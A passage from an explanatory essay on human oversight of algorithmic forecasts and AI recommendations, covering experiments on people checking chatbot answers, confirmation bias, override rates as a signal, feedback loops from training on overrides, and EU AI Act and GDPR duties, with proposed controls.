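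The chatbot's original answer was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and 72 of them still ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining its replies.

Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall. They were more accurate than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

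Participants in the second experiment had more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read the model's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the model. Those with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. Overall, the freelancers did no better than if they had accepted every answer the model gave.

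Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who found support for one of the model's claims may have taken that as support for the whole answer. The effect also appeared among the 39 participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

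A separate group of ten people worked without the model and got 73% right. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two did worse than almost everyone. The group was small and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random, so its results are weak evidence about whether seeing the model's answer did harm.

These participants knew little about the subjects, whereas managers often know things the software doesn't. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. They think those participants may have succeeded by relying on their own answer when they knew it and deferring to the chatbot when they didn't. If so, a manager is a useful check mainly where she has knowledge of her own, as the car-parts merchants did with new products.

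### Can an oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can make matters worse. People are generally unable to do the checking the policies require. The policies then make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility when the algorithms cause harm. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

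People can be good overseers in the right setting. Merchants at the second spare-parts chain raised profitability by changing the algorithm's forecasts, but merchants at the first retailer reduced it. This supports Green's demand for evidence, because nobody could have known without a trial which would happen.

Another reply is that an advance review can't replace someone who sees each case. A committee that approves a forecasting system in January can't know that a competitor will close in June. Green's proposal allows for someone to see each case, as long as the agency can show that this person helps.

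The law can also limit the use of oversight as an excuse. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't escape those duties just by adding a human reviewer. This answers part of Green's objection, although a company could still blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

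Before relying on managers to catch errors, a company can apply half of Green's proposal by checking its own records to see how many they have caught. It doesn't need the other half, public approval, for its sales forecasts.

### When the overseer also trains the model

An overseer who misses an error usually does harm once. If her decisions are also training data, the next model learns the error too.

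The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows how bad such data could be. Participants' final answers were right on about 545 of 768 questions. The chatbot's original answer was wrong on 72 of those, so participants were right on about 473 of the 576 questions it had answered correctly. They therefore rejected about 103 right answers and corrected 72 wrong ones.

If a developer trained only on these departures, about 59% of the labels would be wrong. If the developer trained on all the final answers, 29% would be wrong, compared with 25% of the chatbot's original answers. The calculation is rough because it counts undecided participants as having departed from a right answer, and because the chatbot sometimes changed its answer during the conversation.

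The managers whose overrides trained the model are poor judges of the retrained version. If it has learned a manager's habit of adding 20 units every December, its December forecast looks right to her and she accepts it. The company sees fewer overrides and may conclude that the model has improved.

### What a falling override rate can mean

Suppose managers used to override 20% of recommendations and now override about 8%. The two lower rows of this invented example show how differently that can come about:

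| Situation | Recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Override rate | Errors that get through, per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 80% | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Better model | 5% | 80% | 5% | 9% | 1 |
| Tired reviewers | 20% | 30% | 3% | 8% | 14 |

The company could tell alert reviewers from tired ones by planting errors. It might show managers 50 forecasts deliberately set far too high or too low and count how many they correct. Alert reviewers would catch about 40 and tired ones about 15, a gap too large to be chance. The company has to remove the planted forecasts before anyone orders stock or trains a model on them. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

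Managers may also have given up on overriding the software. If it applies only a tenth of each adjustment, a manager who enters +50 raises the forecast by only 5 units. That may not seem worth the trouble, so she may stop correcting errors she still notices. Blind forecasts can reveal this, because hers will differ from the software's as much as before even though she has stopped overriding it.

None of these checks would reveal that a model has learned the managers' biases. Managers would still catch the planted errors, and their blind forecasts would agree with the model's. The errors they share with the model would show up only when the forecasts are compared with actual outcomes.

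An overall override rate can also hide selective overrides. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys in which 242 experienced managers rated a hypothetical employee with an algorithm's help. About 60% used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, compared with 42% when it recommended a low one. Their reluctance to use low recommendations was associated with worry about their relationship with the employee. A company should therefore calculate override rates separately for favourable and unfavourable recommendations.

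### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what human overseers of a high-risk system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The system must reach its users in a form that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These requirements are taken from the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the law as amended to 27 July 2026.

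A system that accepts a manager's order for 150 units and then quietly orders 124 would be hard to reconcile with the right to override in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. But Article 14 covers the use of the system's output and has no rule on how much an override must count in later training. A company could carry out an override in full and still give it less weight when training the model.

Making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model made mistakes, but the participants still came to trust its wrong answers more. Explaining the bias itself might work better, but overseers also need time and a reason to check. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by focusing on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can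 put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many forecasts a planner reviews each day.

Article 15 adds a duty for developers of high-risk systems that keep learning once they are in use. They must remove the risk that biased outputs feed back into the data the system later works from, or reduce it as far as they can, and take measures against any feedback loops that remain. Training on overrides can create such a loop, since the manager's figure depends partly on the forecast she saw. The wording clearly covers a system that updates itself, but it is less clear whether it covers one that a developer retrains and releases again every few months.

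These duties don't apply to an ordinary sales forecast, because it isn't among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list does include software that selects job applicants or assesses individuals' creditworthiness. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated after the amendment, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

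Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A company that introduces a hiring model in 2027 and keeps retraining it on managers' overrides will have to decide when the retraining counts as a significant design change.

### Is the model evaluating the managers?

A forecasting system can still become high-risk because of how it treats its overseers. Annex III includes AI systems that monitor or evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, and a discount weight for a named manager is a measure of how reliable her judgment is. Its status probably depends on what the company does with it:

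| Use of the discount weight | Probable status under the Commission's draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| One weight for all upward adjustments, with no individual scores | Not high-risk |
| Individual scores shown only to the manager herself, to help her forecast | Not high-risk |
| Individual scores shown to her boss for appraisals | High-risk |
| Individual scores that decide which products she handles | High-risk |
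| Individual weights used only to correct forecasts | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which here is to forecast demand. The guidelines exclude a parcel-tracking system from the category because its monitoring of workers is incidental, but that system reports problems only to the employee in charge. The guidelines also cover systematic evaluation of the quality of someone's work, even if it doesn't affect her pay or hours. A company that stores weights under managers' names, where their superiors can see them, would be wise to assume the system is high-risk.

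The Act exempts some systems that detect patterns in past decisions, but this exemption is unlikely to apply here. Under the guidelines, such a system may compare a finished decision with earlier ones, but it must not derive criteria from earlier decisions and propose a new assessment. A model that changes 150 to 124 based on the manager's past overrides seems to do that.

Profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, rules out every exemption. In the guidelines' example, a system that looks for unusual hiring decisions loses its exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters. But the European Commission lists an audit of past hiring decisions as exempt if it uses anonymised data and doesn't influence current applications. A company therefore faces much less legal difficulty if it looks for bias across all its managers than if it scores each one.

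The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't be binding, according to the European Commission's companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

#### Rights under data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the system is high-risk. A discount weight linked to a manager is personal data, so the company has to tell her that it processes such data and why. She can ask for a copy and have inaccurate data corrected, such as a colleague's override stored in her record. A weight that the company calculated properly from a short record is harder to challenge as inaccurate.

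If the company's legal basis for scoring her is its "legitimate interests", she can also object for reasons related to her own situation. The company must then stop scoring her unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

Under the GDPR, software alone may make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only in limited circumstances, and the person can usually demand that a human reconsider them. Reducing a manager's forecast from 150 to 124 probably doesn't affect her seriously enough to qualify, but automatically cutting her bonus because the model gives her overrides a low weight might. Most managers whose overrides a model discounts will therefore be able to see their data, but may have no legal right to have the discount reconsidered.

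### Controls and the failures they address

A company can give managers more protection than the law requires, and some of the same measures also make its model more reliable.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records of the recommendation, the override and the corrected value | The model learns from its own corrections | A precondition for the forecasting studies, but its own benefit is untested there |
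| Managers see how far the software discounted them | They don't know that their knowledge is being ignored | Proposed; Zara's revenue display is a distant precedent |
| A way to contest a discount | An outdated or mistaken weight stays in use | Proposed |
| A named person approves new weights | Nobody is responsible for a harmful change | Proposed |
| Regular comparison with outcomes for each group affected | A better average hides worse results for some | Researchers have used such comparisons to find harmful overrides; routine use is a proposal |
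| Managers can adjust how the algorithm weighs its inputs | They reject advice they don't understand | Tested once, for use of the algorithm and not for accuracy |

**Records.** Suppose the software forecasts 100 and a manager raises it to 150. Demand usually rises by half as much as her adjustments predict, so the software corrects her figure to 125. If it stores 125 as her override, the next calculation will treat her adjustments as fully accurate. It will then raise her weight from 0.5 to 1 and leave her next +50 uncorrected. Storing the forecast, her override and the corrected figure in separate fields prevents this. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a longer record that runs from the source data through the recommendation and the action to the feedback.

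The software can show a manager how much it discounts her overrides. For example, she might see that she entered 150, that the software used 125, and that her last 40 increases were, on average, about twice as large as they should have been. She can then learn from her record or explain why this month is different. But knowing the discount also makes it easier for her to cancel it by exaggerating, as in the spiral described earlier.

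A manager might contest the discount on her forecasts by saying that they have improved since the company calculated her weight. Sales alone can't prove her right, so whoever reviews her claim needs the power to order the test described earlier, in which some shops stock her full figure. The reviewer shouldn't be the analyst who set the weight.

The person who approves new weights is also an overseer, and can make the same mistakes as the participants in the confirmation-bias experiments. If an analyst recommends new weights and supplies only supporting figures, the approver will probably agree. The company could have a second analyst write the case against the change, much as some participants read arguments for both answers. It could also decide beforehand what would count against approval, such as a larger error in the latest three months. An approver who has to sign off new weights every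 day will soon stop reading them, so it makes sense to change them less often.

**Adjustable inputs.** In the experiment with employee ratings, managers who could change the weight of each part of the customer feedback used the low-rating algorithm 63% of the time, about as often as other managers used the high-rating one. Letting managers change the final score had no such effect. The researchers think managers who changed the calculation felt they understood it, which made them more willing to use the algorithm. But these managers could also have changed the weights to get the rating they wanted.

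**Results by group.** Suppose a correction reduces the average forecast error from 20 units to 15 in 900 company-owned shops but raises it from 20 to 28 in 100 independent ones. The overall average falls to 16.3, so an approver who sees only that figure will welcome the change. For a hiring model, the groups would consist of applicants, and the company would need a holdout or some other way to learn about those it rejected.

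The company should choose which groups to compare before it looks at the results. If it compares 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about one will appear to differ even if the correction affects them all equally. Repeating the comparison on the following months' data will usually show whether the difference is real.
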